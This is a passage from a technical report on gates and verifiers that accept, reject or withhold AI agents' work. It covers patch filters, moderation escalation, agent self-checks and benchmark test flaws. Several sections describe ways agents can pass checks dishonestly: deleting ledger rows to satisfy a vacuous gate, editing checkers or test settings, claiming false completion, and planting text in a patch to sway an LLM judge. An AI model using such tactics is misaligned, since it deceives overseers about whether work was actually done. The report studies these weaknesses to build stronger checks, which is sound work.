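The share of this judge's UNKNOWNs that reflect missing evidence depends on how often evidence is missing. If the decisive result is missing for 50 of the next 1,000 patches, the judge will return UNKNOWN on about 30 of those and about 95 of the other 950, so only 24% of its UNKNOWNs will reflect missing evidence. It will also decide about 20 patches without the evidence it needs. The shop should check how many of the corresponding decisions in the test were PASS verdicts, because patches that pass would reach customers.

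An unnecessary UNKNOWN isn't always a bad decision, since the judge may be unable to interpret the evidence it has. The shop can find out by forcing a verdict on the 20 complete cases that the judge withheld. If 19 of those verdicts are right, the judge could probably have decided them, and withholding them mostly creates work for the programmer. If only 12 are right, the judge was right to withhold them, and the shop may need a stronger one. (Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, so a real test should be larger.)

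The shop should also measure the judge's accuracy on the cases it did decide, and compare that with the accuracy of the forced verdicts on the same cases. This separates the effect of withholding difficult cases from any change the new prompt makes to the other verdicts. Because the shop knows which result it removed from each copy, it can also check whether the judge gives that missing result as its reason for answering UNKNOWN.

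The results apply only to the conditions of the test. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, deferred on 6% of good retail plans with two actions but 61% of those with eight. The shop would have to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the type of task or the amount of work the judge reviews at once.

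## Does withholding doubtful work make the released work more reliable?

Withholding doubtful work can make the released work more reliable, but some of the withheld work will be good. In one of FinVerify's tests, about half of it was. A team also needs to know whether the same compute or staff time would have achieved more elsewhere.

### Two filters around a repair agent

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested two filters around an agent that repairs bugs in Google's code. A developer reviews every patch before it enters the codebase, so "released" here means shown to a developer, and a bad patch that passes the filters wastes review time rather than harming customers.

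The first filter, bug abstention, runs before the agent starts work. A small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the title and description of a bug and predicts in one word whether the agent will succeed. If its probability for "success" is below 0.5, the agent doesn't attempt the repair. The model isn't given the code, so this step takes little compute. Its prompt includes five guidelines that the team drew up from 50 other bugs. For example, the report should describe the problem clearly, point to the relevant code and call for only a small change.

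The second filter, patch validation, judges each patch after the agent writes it. It discards a patch if it doesn't build, if it breaks tests that depend directly on the changed files, or if the last test command in the attempt failed. A model then reads the bug report and the original files and writes a specification of what a correct fix must do. A second model call compares the patch with the specification and answers yes or no. The patch scores zero if the answer is no, and otherwise gets a confidence score based on the probabilities of the tokens in the reply. The team tried showing every patch that got a "yes", only those scoring in the top quarter, and only those in the top tenth.

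Writing the specification first reduced the share of bad patches that validation accepted to 28%, compared with 64% when the judge read the agent's whole log instead.

The main test used 174 bugs that people had reported. Each came with a hidden test that fails on the old code and passes on a correct fix. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted every bug 20 times, and on average 11% of its attempts succeeded. The last two columns below show the expected result if a developer looks at one randomly chosen remaining attempt per bug, calculated by multiplying the success rate by the number of bugs.

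| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate | Good patches | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| bug abstention | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| abstention, then every "yes" | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| abstention, then top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| abstention, then top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

The strictest setting spares developers 148 failed attempts but withholds 14 good patches. It is better than showing everything only if a good patch is worth less than about ten wasted reviews. Nearly half of the patches developers see at this setting are still wrong, so no setting comes close to the 95% that the online shop would need to release patches without review.

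Bug abstention gives up the most potential fixes. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts. The published percentages imply that abstention kept about 17 of these and rejected about 30. It also kept about 21 of the 127 bugs that the agent never fixed.

Patch validation alone had a 29% success rate at its strictest setting, so the two filters together did much better than either alone. This is slightly surprising because both use the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch can bias the validation model toward judging the attempt successful, whereas the abstention model sees only the report. The reports that the abstention model accepted were longer than those it rejected (1,239 characters on average, compared with 772) and mentioned more names from the code. Someone whose bug the agent declines might therefore have it accepted after adding detail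 to the report.

The filtered results also depend on having many attempts to choose from. With both filters, the agent made 780 attempts, 20 at each of 39 bugs, while one unfiltered attempt per bug takes 174. The extra attempts are why the number of good patches can rise from 8 to 10 after validation. If the agent had produced just one good patch for a bug, validation would have shown it 54% of the time when every "yes" counted and 16% of the time at the strictest setting.

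The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 13 percentage points for abstention, 15 for validation and 39 for both. Measured from the unfiltered 11%, the gains would be 10, 18 and 42. The 15-point gain is instead measured from the 14% that remains after the build and regression tests, up to 29%, and the 39-point gain fits the same baseline (53% minus 14%). The 13-point gain is probably the difference between 11% and the 24% that abstention reaches when the team also leaves out attempts that produced no patch.

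### Bugs that arrive with better evidence

Abstention makes little sense for machine-reported bugs, because the report contains a stack trace (a record of where the program failed) or a test that reproduces the fault. Cambronero and colleagues therefore tested only patch validation on these bugs.

The first set contained 198 null-pointer bugs, in which a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. They came from a live deployment, where the agent made up to five attempts at each. Reviewers accepted 38% of the patches that passed the build and regression tests. Acceptance rose to 46% when validation kept only the top quarter of these patches, and to 62% when it kept only the top tenth. Showing reviewers every patch that validation marked "yes" gave little improvement. The reviewers were the owners of the code or, for patches that no owner had seen, the researchers themselves.

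The second set contained 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as memory errors. Here each patch first had to pass a test that reproduces the bug. Only about half of the patches that passed were acceptable, so a reproduction test alone is a weak check. Strict validation raised the share to 62%, and the version without a specification raised it slightly more, to 65%.

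Showing developers more patches worked better still. Among four patches that had passed the reproduction test, at least one was acceptable 74% of the time. For data races, where two parts of a program use the same memory at once, validation added nothing. The team suspects that many of these patches stop the race by locking too much code, which a Google developer wouldn't accept. Once a strong test has removed the obvious failures, the remaining patches are harder for a model to separate, and it may be better to spend a few more minutes of a developer's time than to add another filter.

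### Sending doubtful labels to people

Content moderation is a simpler case of withholding because the system only assigns a label, then decides whether to trust it or send the item to a person. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had a language model label texts for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Besides "yes" and "no", the model could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy didn't define the case clearly enough. Items with too little evidence go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the policy lead to new guidelines.

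Models gave one of the two inconclusive answers on fewer than 5% of items, so the system doesn't rely on those answers alone. A small statistical model, trained on past labels, estimates how likely each label is to be right. It combines the language model's probabilities for the possible labels, its stated confidence and the two inconclusive answers. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a person reviews the item.

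For GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the test set contained about 900 labels, 150 of them wrong. The published scores are enough to work out how many correct and wrong labels the system trusted. The table compares the system with trusting every label and with a common rule that escalates when the model's two most likely labels have similar probabilities.

| Rule | Human reviews | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Cost in the paper | Cost of missed errors and reviews |
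|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trust every label | 0 | 100% | 83% | $127 | $127 |
| similar probabilities | 331 | 63% | 94% | $132 | $207 |
| trained predictor | 148 | 84% | 94% | $38 | $118 |

Withholding makes the remaining labels more reliable here. When the trained predictor is used to decide which labels to withhold, 45 of the 752 that remain are wrong, compared with 150 of the original 900. The predictor reaches the same selective accuracy as the simpler rule with fewer than half as many reviews.

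ZDNet Korea reported that accuracy rose from 81% to 94% in this comparison, but those figures are F1 scores, which measure how well each rule identifies correct labels. The labels each rule accepted were about equally accurate, and the predictor scored higher because it accepted many more of them.

The saving reported in the paper is also much too large. An undetected error costs about $0.85, and a review costs 0.64 times as much, or about $0.54. Catching an error should therefore replace a cost of $0.85 with one of $0.54, but the paper's formula removes the $0.85 from the total and then subtracts it again as a credit. If each error is counted once, the 45 missed errors cost $38 and the 148 reviews cost $80. The total of $118 is only about 7% below the cost of trusting every label, and the saving would disappear if a review cost $0.60.

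The saving is small because reviews are expensive. A review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, so it is worthwhile only if the label has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. About 71% of the labels the predictor escalated were wrong, so its reviews save slightly more than they cost. Only 35% of the labels the simpler rule escalated were wrong, so its reviews lose money. This calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

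On a second dataset of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the results varied between models. For two of the open models, the predictor did no better than the simpler rule, even by the paper's own formula.

### Verifiers that look for their own evidence

A verifier can also reduce doubt by investigating before it decides. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for computer-using agents, which operate phones and desktops through the screen. After the agent finishes, the verifier inspects the apps and files on the machine, lists the task's requirements, then chooses checks for each, such as reading a file or querying an app's database.

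VeriCUA marks each requirement MET, UNMET or UNKNOWN. It then combines the verdicts on the mandatory requirements using the usual truth table, and abstains if the result is UNKNOWN. The agent's own claim to have finished can't make a requirement MET, and a requirement is UNMET only if two separate checks refute it.

The table compares VeriCUA with a program that a model writes for each task and that must answer yes or no. AndroidWorld contains phone tasks, OSWorld contains desktop tasks, and ScienceBoard contains tasks in scientific software.

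| Environment | Verifier | Good among accepted runs | Share of good runs accepted | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | generated program | 77.8% | 84.8% | 100% | 82.4% |
| | VeriCUA | 90.6% | 87.9% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | generated program | 70.6% | 78.1% | 100% | 75.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 80.3% | 71.3% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | generated program | 50.9% | 72.5% | 100% | 76.9% |
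| | VeriCUA | 77.4% | 60.0% | 70% | 91.6% |

The runs that VeriCUA accepts are more reliable in all three environments. On OSWorld and ScienceBoard, the tradeoff is that it accepts fewer of the good runs. Its true reliability on OSWorld is probably higher than the table shows, since the team estimates that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false accepts there were good runs that the benchmark wrongly failed.

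Better evidence helped more than caution did. When VeriCUA could use only the screen on AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of cases and got 88% of those right. With access to stored files and databases as well, it decided 82% and got 95% of those right, while the number of false accepts stayed at three. Many of the earlier UNKNOWN verdicts had occurred because VeriCUA could not see enough of the machine's state. Compute use was moderate, at 39,200 tokens per AndroidWorld run, compared with 16,200 for the generated program.

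When VeriCUA has only a recording of the run, it can't go back to the machine for more evidence. If a task remains unresolved, it falls back on a model's quick verdict from before the investigation rather than abstaining. Sun and colleagues compared three judges with equal verification budgets on OSReward, a set of 1,019 recordings with human labels. VeriCUA was right on 86.4% of them, compared with 84.8% and 83.5% for the other two.

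In the appendix, VeriCUA at its full budget was right on 87.2% of the recordings, using roughly 350,000 tokens per recording. OSReward's own judge, which makes a single call to the same model, was right on 87.0%. VeriCUA was clearly better only on the 284 hardest recordings, where it got 70.4% right compared with 57.0% for the single call. This suggests using the single call first and saving VeriCUA for cases that look difficult.

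### A verifier inside the working agent

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence from opinion more strictly. In its system, six model roles propose checks, run them and review the results, but an ordinary program decides the verdict. One role turns the task into a list of acceptance conditions without seeing the agent's work, so the agent can't redefine its goal as something easier. The five possible verdicts, from best to worst, are VERIFIED, SUPPORTED, PARTIAL, UNVERIFIED and REFUTED. A crashed check never counts as evidence, and only a conclusive check can refute a candidate.

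The first experiment used 445 recorded runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line, with five for each of 89 tasks. The verifier had to pick the best run for each task. All five runs were good for 50 tasks and none was good for 3, so the choice mattered for only 36. Agent-as-a-Verifier picked a good run for 30 of these. A verifier that gives numerical scores from the written record did so for 24 with the same model. Its best published setup, which used another model, did so for about 28.

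Ties may have helped the new system. A task counted as a success if a good run was among the top-ranked ones, and a scale with five verdicts produces ties more easily than fine-grained scores do.

The verifier in this experiment always had to pick a run and could not abstain. In two of the six failures, it couldn't perform the decisive checks, rated all five runs UNVERIFIED, and chose wrongly. A gate would have withheld the work in those two cases.

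In the second experiment, the verifier ran while the agent was still working and returned counterexamples when a claim failed. On two of the three benchmarks, it also sent the agent back to work, up to three times, if the agent tried to stop without a certificate.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With verifier | Solved only with verifier | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
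| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Each task had only one run per version, and a split as uneven as 16 to 6 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. But the combined split across the three benchmarks is 30 to 9, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical test to detect. The verifier refuted that answer by analysis, and the agent then found the right one.

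This gain comes from feedback rather than from withholding, because the agent can use the counterexample in a FAIL to repair its work. The verifier also made runs take about ten times as long, and the plain agent didn't get that extra time. Some of the improvement may have come from the agent's extra work after a FAIL, which a simple instruction to try again could also produce.

### Free checks before a model judge

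A team with a smaller budget could start with checks that need no model. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) calls these checks gates, a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this report. Each gate is a short piece of ordinary code that tests, for example, whether an answer is empty or of the wrong type. A model judge reviews only the answers that pass the gates. An agent that has used up its permitted rejections abstains and names the check that stopped it.

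The pilot used five questions, each requiring the agent to link four facts from a set of paragraphs. All versions of the agent ran on the same small model, with 8 billion parameters.

| Version | Runs | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain agent | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| with planner | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| with gates | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| with planner and gates | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
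| with planner, gates and judges | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The gates corrected eight answers at no extra model cost, while the judges corrected one. But two things weaken the contrast with the plain agent. The second run of each question with gates reproduced the first exactly, so the eight correct answers come from four questions. The versions with gates also had guards, which among other things stop an agent from repeating a tool call. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that the guards alone might have prevented the plain agent's endless searching.

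The pilot was meant to measure silent errors, meaning wrong answers that the agent delivers as if nothing had gone wrong. None occurred in any version, because the small model either got stuck or answered correctly. The pilot therefore could not test whether withholding makes answers more reliable, though the gates did help the agent finish.

With two larger models, the plain agent did finish and sometimes gave fluent wrong answers. Some of these passed every gate because they were well formed, but the judge rejected them because the evidence didn't support them. These runs were exploratory and produced no counts. They suggest that free gates catch malformed work from any model, and that a judge becomes more useful as the agent's mistakes become more plausible.

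The judges could also be unreasonable. One rejected all five plans it reviewed because they didn't guarantee what a search would return, which no plan can do. The judge's only useful catch was an answer that was just a literal placeholder, which the team could later check for in three lines of code. The team recommends running a judge during development and turning each recurring catch into a free check in code.

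### Proofs that nobody has confirmed

Withholding doubtful work should be especially valuable in research mathematics, where an expert can take days to refute a plausible wrong answer. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes the loop used by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, in which one part generates a proof, a second checks it and a third revises it.

According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Aletheia autonomously solved four open problems in a study of 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also attempted First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians took from their current research, and a majority of assessors accepted six of its answers.

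Neither result shows how reliable Aletheia is when it offers a proof. Four solved problems would be consistent with a verifier that passed five proofs, one of them wrong, or hundreds, nearly all of them wrong. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how often Aletheia returned no solution, how many proofs its verifier passed, and how many of those proofs were rejected by experts.

Dividing the study's larger count of 13 resolved problems by 700 does not give a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the 13 include solutions already in the literature, and that the 700 problems were labeled "open" in a database without separate confirmation.

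*QED* (2026) describes another proof agent, whose verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, or about 8%. The agent keeps its prover and verifier separate because sharing context between them had led to circular reasoning. It produced complete solutions to 5 of 18 research projects proposed by experts. The low acceptance rate shows that the verifier is strict, but measuring its accuracy would require checking both the 17 proofs it accepted and a sample of the 197 it rejected.

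OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems that an internal model had attempted, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at the time, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. A fail-closed gate would have withheld that half. Releasing an UNKNOWN can be reasonable if each manuscript is labeled to show whether anyone has confirmed it and readers can check the work before they rely on it, but it leaves the checking to them.

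### What the comparisons hold constant

The table lists the experiments that compare a system with a simpler alternative. For the repair agent, selective accuracy is the share of shown patches that are good.

| Task | Verifier or filter | Accuracy of the alternative | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human-reported bugs | bug abstention | 11% | 22% | 21% | one short model call per bug |
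| human-reported bugs | both filters, strictest | 11% | 7% | 53% | 20 attempts per remaining bug, plus tests and two model calls per patch |
| null-pointer bugs | patch validation, strictest | 38% | not given | 62% | two model calls per patch |
| sanitizer bugs | patch validation, strictest | 50% | not given | 62% | two model calls per patch |
| text moderation | trained predictor | 83% | 84% | 94% | 148 reviews per 900 labels |
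| phone tasks | VeriCUA | 82% | 82% | 95% | 2.4 times the tokens of a generated program |
| choosing among terminal runs | Agent-as-a-Verifier | 24 of 36 | always chooses | 30 of 36 | tens of minutes per run |
| four-fact questions | VReAct's gates and guards | no answers | 80% | 8 of 8 | about 6% more tokens |

Few of these comparisons use equal compute. VeriCUA matches budgets, but only on recordings, where it can't abstain. The plain and gated agents in VReAct used almost the same number of tokens, but by accident, because the plain agent ran until it hit its limit. The repair agent's filters had 20 attempts to choose from, and Agent-as-a-Verifier had ten times as long. Neither team tested its agent with the same resources and no filter.

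It is also hard to separate the benefits of abstaining and of using a better verifier. A clean test keeps the work and the evidence fixed and changes only what happens to doubtful cases. The moderation study does this, since it applies every rule to the same labels. Bug abstention comes close, because it withholds tasks before there is any patch to verify. Patch validation, Agent-as-a-Verifier and VReAct all add new checks as well as changing how doubtful cases are handled.

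VeriCUA includes one comparison that meets both conditions. Sun and colleagues ran the verifier three times on each task in a set of mostly difficult phone tasks, then combined the same three verdicts in two ways. The first rule kept any decided verdict, but abstained if the runs disagreed or none had decided. It settled 78% of cases, with two false accepts and two false rejects. The second was a majority vote that counted each abstention as a FAIL. It settled every case, with at most four false accepts but about 20 false rejects.

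The third verdict barely changed the reliability of the accepted runs. It mainly stopped the verifier from rejecting good runs, as the cost calculations predict for a gate that already rejects when in doubt. In the moderation case, where every label would otherwise have been trusted, withholding cut the errors that got through from 150 to 45. How much UNKNOWN improves the released work therefore depends on what the system would otherwise do with doubtful cases.

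## How do gates come to pass bad work or block good work?

An UNKNOWN verdict helps only if the gate detects that it can't judge the work. Some gates return PASS on worthless work or FAIL on correct work, and nobody looks further because the result seems conclusive.

### Checks that an empty file passes

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a gate that checks an agent's repair of an unbalanced ledger. The gate tests whether debits equal credits and whether every transaction has a category. An agent that deletes all the transactions passes both tests, since debits and credits are both zero and no transaction lacks a category. The agent's instructions forbid deleting rows, but the gate doesn't check for deletions.

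This defect is called vacuity. A gate is vacuous if its condition holds when the work is absent or empty. A vacuous gate runs its checks and passes because there is nothing to fail them, unlike Jeon's gate, which passed because some of its checks had not run. A reviewer who reads the ledger gate line by line will find no mistake, because debits should equal credits and transactions should have categories.

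A gate can also find nothing to check because its own search is too narrow. One gate in the same collection was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It read the abbreviations of known law reports from a reference file, searched the document for citations that used them, and compared each one with the file. When the team gave it a made-up case from a series that the file didn't list, the search found no citations, so the gate returned PASS.

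The remedy is to check first that the work is there. The ledger gate now has a list of the original transactions and fails the work if any are missing, which also catches an agent that deletes only a few. But such a requirement can be too strict. If the right repair was to remove a duplicate entry, the gate would reject a correct ledger.

### Checks that take their answer from the work

Suppose the online shop's bug check calculates the expected tax by calling the function that the agent just edited. The expected and actual amounts will always match, even if both are double what they should be. Bhardwaj and colleagues call it self-attestation when the thing under test controls the value that the check relies on. Requiring the work to exist doesn't catch this, because nothing is missing.

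They found an example in their own engine, which requires a written reason with every PASS. The engine checked whether the reason was blank by calling the reason's own text-trimming function. In Python, a gate can return a special text object with its own version of this function. In the example, the text was blank but its function returned "looks-fine", so the engine accepted a PASS without a reason. The engine now uses Python's built-in function, which the text can't replace.

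In another example, an installer's test used a stand-in for the user's Python system. The stand-in accepted every installation, but many real systems refuse the kind this installer attempted. The test passed, and the installer failed on those systems.

The remedy is to take the expected value from a source the work can't change. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't be free to edit its own tests. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), an essay on chip design, treats any edit to a test as a change to the requirements. The edit may be legitimate, because tests can be wrong, but someone other than the agent has to approve it.

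### Measuring gates with spoiled work

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how often gates have such faults by spoiling work their gates had accepted and running the gates again. Their catalogue has 69 tasks from law, finance, medicine and software, each with its own gate. If a gate's author also writes the bad examples, the test mostly covers mistakes the author had already thought of. The team therefore used two methods to produce the bad variants without consulting the gates.

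A program made the first set by emptying files, leaving only blank space or replacing the content with filler. It was not allowed to load a gate, read a gate's source code, treat tasks differently by name or run other programs, and an automatic test of its code enforced these limits. Each variant counted as bad because of the edit, whatever the gate later returned.

For the second set, five AI agents saw a task's purpose and a piece of accepted work, but not the gate. They wrote edits that met the wording of the requirement but defeated its purpose. One kind of edit kept the heading of a contract clause and negated the obligation underneath. Another made a program depend on a software version that nobody had released.

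The team acknowledges that the separation isn't perfect. The same people wrote the gates and the editing program, and all the starting material had already passed the gates.

The paper reports 47 vacuous gates in code that had shipped and passed review. Its breakdown of the 47 doesn't quite support that description:

- 20 cases in which a gate accepted bad work
- 14 in which it still did so after a partial repair
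- 11 in which it reported a rejection as INCAPACITY
- 2 in which it rejected good work

So 34 of the 47 were false accepts, and the list counts defects rather than gates, so one gate may appear more than once.

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 bad variants (171 from the program and 38 from the agents) and rejected none of 62 harmless edits. If the bad variants had been a random sample of bad work, this result would put the false-accept rate below about 1.8% with 95% confidence. But the team had repaired the gates using the faults that these kinds of variants exposed, so the result doesn't show how often the gates would accept other kinds of bad work. Similarly, if the shop's testers write a test for each of ten bad patches that their suite missed, the suite will catch those ten next time but may still miss an eleventh.

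The team then left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of edit, which kept the structure of the work but removed its content. These edits produced data files with every field present but empty, documents with headings and no text, and programs whose functions did nothing. The gates accepted 21 of 67 variants. Seven of the 21 turned out not to be bad. One task, for example, required tests without fixed waiting times, and emptied tests have none. Without those seven, the gates accepted 14 of 60, or 23.3% (95% interval 14% to 35%). The team describes rechecking only the accepted variants, so if some of the 46 rejected ones were also mislabelled, the true rate would be a little higher.

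Three of the 14 came from an incomplete repair. The team had corrected a gate for operations manuals after it passed a manual with all seven required headings and nothing under them. They hadn't made the same correction to similar gates for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing contracts, so a contract made up only of headings still passed. The original edits couldn't reveal this because emptying a file also removes its headings, and the gates did check for those.

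The 23.3% doesn't predict how often these gates would pass an agent's bad work, since the team designed the edits to expose one weakness. It does show that the earlier result was zero because the old kind of variant could find no more faults. More variants of that kind would also have given zero, so a team needs a different kind of edit to find more. Neither set of variants could have exposed self-attestation in the engine, because both change the agent's files, while the fault is in the code that reads them. The team found its examples of self-attestation when two commercial coding agents audited the engine.

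### Tests that reject correct solutions

People who write gates seem to know more about the bad work their gates let through than about the good work they block. Before building the variants, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six defects by hand. The gates' documentation mentioned three of the four that passed bad work and neither of the two that blocked good work. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a plausible explanation for the difference is that people often know which mistakes their checks ignore and usually haven't thought of the valid work their checks refuse.

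Coding benchmarks provide a larger sample of blocked work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that experts had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

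One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose but that does not appear in the problem description. A correct fix that used another name therefore made the test file fail to load. The benchmark counted this as a failure, but the result was an UNKNOWN because no test of the program's behaviour had run. A gate that separates loading errors from wrong results would have exposed this flaw.

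It would not have helped with a problem from the mathematics library SymPy. The original change fixed three bugs, but the problem description covers only one. The tests ran properly but failed correct fixes of the described bug because the other two bugs remained.

Tests that require details missing from the task description favour agents that have seen the answer. In a problem from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its reasoning included the remark that the parameter may have been added around Django 4.1.

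The 59.4% applies only to the problems the engineers reviewed, which were ones o3 found difficult. It comes to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 are flawed. Reviewing failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because an incomplete fix that passes looks like a success.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and 200 were found to be broken, while human engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that pass incomplete fixes. The engineers named these as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared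 with 4.1% in the agents' review, so lenient tests may be harder for agents to spot.

Outside benchmarks, lenient tests can be the larger problem. Google's repair agent, for instance, often wrote patches that passed a test reproducing the bug but that reviewers found unacceptable.

A single change can expose both kinds of error. Wang gives the example of a buffer that passes data between two parts of a chip. A faulty version keeps accepting data when the receiver pauses, even though the buffer has nowhere to store it. A short test in which the receiver never pauses will pass this version. A stricter test might compare the new buffer with the old one at every clock tick, but this would reject a correct design that adds only the delay the requirements allow. The right test checks that all the data arrives in order, and uses separate checks for speed and permitted delay.

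### When agents check their own work

An agent often writes and runs its own tests before reporting that it has finished. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable the results of these tests are in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They ran ten models three times on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

In each run, three judge models looked for the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, then classified its first round of checks, up to the first repair, as "error", "no-error" or "unresolved". An unresolved result, such as a timeout, corresponds to UNKNOWN. To find out whether the solution was correct at that point, the team repeated the agent's commands in a fresh environment, stopped at the same moment and ran the benchmark's official tests.

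The table shows four of the models and the average of all ten.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Correct when the agent found no error | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
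| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| average of ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of the runs with a complete solution. When they found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. When they found none, the average chance that the solution was correct rose from 32% to only 52%. Opus-4.8 did best in this respect, but about a third of the solutions that passed its checks were still wrong. The shop needs a 95% chance that a patch is correct, so it could not release patches based on these checks.

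Stronger models often detected a smaller share of their errors, probably because the mistakes they still make are harder to see.

Fewer than 1% of the checks were unresolved, but this makes the checks look more conclusive than they were. The judges had to record "no-error" for any check that succeeded, however narrow. An agent could meet that standard by confirming that a required file existed, even if nobody had looked inside it. In this report's terms, such a check returns PASS for the file's existence and UNKNOWN for every other requirement. Luo and colleagues did not count narrow checks separately, so we can't tell from their results how many wrong solutions survived because the checks were too narrow.

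The classification is also uncertain. On 20 runs with human-reviewed labels, the three judges were right 77 to 87% of the time. The final figures combine the judges' votes, which may be more accurate than any one judge's.

To improve checking, the team trained smaller models on examples from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. Each small model worked until it had a complete solution, right or wrong. GLM-5.2 then took over from that point, checked the solution and repaired it if necessary. The team warned GLM-5.2 against deriving the expected result from the program under test, which would be self-attestation. They kept the successful runs and trained each small model only on GLM-5.2's part.

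This raised the success rates of three Qwen3.5 models on Terminal-Bench by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Training on the stronger model's complete runs raised them by only 1.1 to 8.6 points and lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6 to 26 points. The new method changed SWE-bench Verified scores by between −2.2 and +4.3 points. A likely reason is that a small model has to find its own mistakes, which differ from those of a stronger model.

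Part of the gain came from first solutions, which improved by 5.5 points on average. The net gain from work after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. Luo and colleagues don't report whether a "no-error" result became more reliable, so a pipeline would still need a separate gate.

### Text that sways a judge

A candidate may contain text written to influence the model judging it. For example, a patch might include a comment that a senior engineer has already approved the change. Such a comment has no effect on a test suite that runs the code.

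Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding any judge, however bad, to a deterministic gate can't add false accepts if a candidate needs a PASS from both. Any bad candidate that passes both has passed the deterministic gate, so that gate alone would have released it too. A good candidate that the gate rejects is still rejected, so false rejects can only stay the same or rise.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, 300 of them good, the tests passed 270 good patches and 70 bad ones. Suppose the shop adds a judge that passes 80% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, with mistakes independent of the tests' mistakes. The last column shows the results if text in the bad patches makes the judge pass all of them.

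| A release requires a PASS from | Good patches released | Bad patches released | Bad patches released if the judge is swayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tests | 270 | 70 | 70 |
| the judge | 240 | 140 | 700 |
| either one | 294 | 196 | 700 |
| both | 216 | 14 | 70 |

The engine in *Bounded Loops* allows only the last rule and reports an error if someone configures another.

An attacker who sways the judge undoes everything it was adding, raising the number of bad releases from 14 to 70. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that the attacker gains nothing that matters, but this is true only in comparison with having no judge. If the judge is there to catch something the tests can't, such as code that copies customers' data to another server, swaying it removes the only protection.

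The result also doesn't guarantee that released work becomes more reliable. A judge that rejected half the good patches and none of the bad ones would leave 135 good and 70 bad. The share of good work would fall from 79% to 66%, even though the number of false accepts stayed the same.

Retries are another exception, because the proof covers only a fixed set of candidates. Suppose an agent's first patch is good, its second is bad, and both pass the tests. Without a judge, the shop releases the good patch. If a judge rejects the good patch and passes the second, the shop releases the bad one. A limit on retries therefore still matters after the shop adds a judge.

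An agent might also attack the gate directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested workers that falsely claimed to have finished, edited the checker, or added a settings file that changed which tests would run. None received a PASS, because the engine ignores workers' claims and scans for forbidden changes before the gate runs. Designing the engine to stop a worker that deletes its own work is harder, because the result depends on whether that particular gate is vacuous.

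### UNKNOWNs that someone causes on purpose

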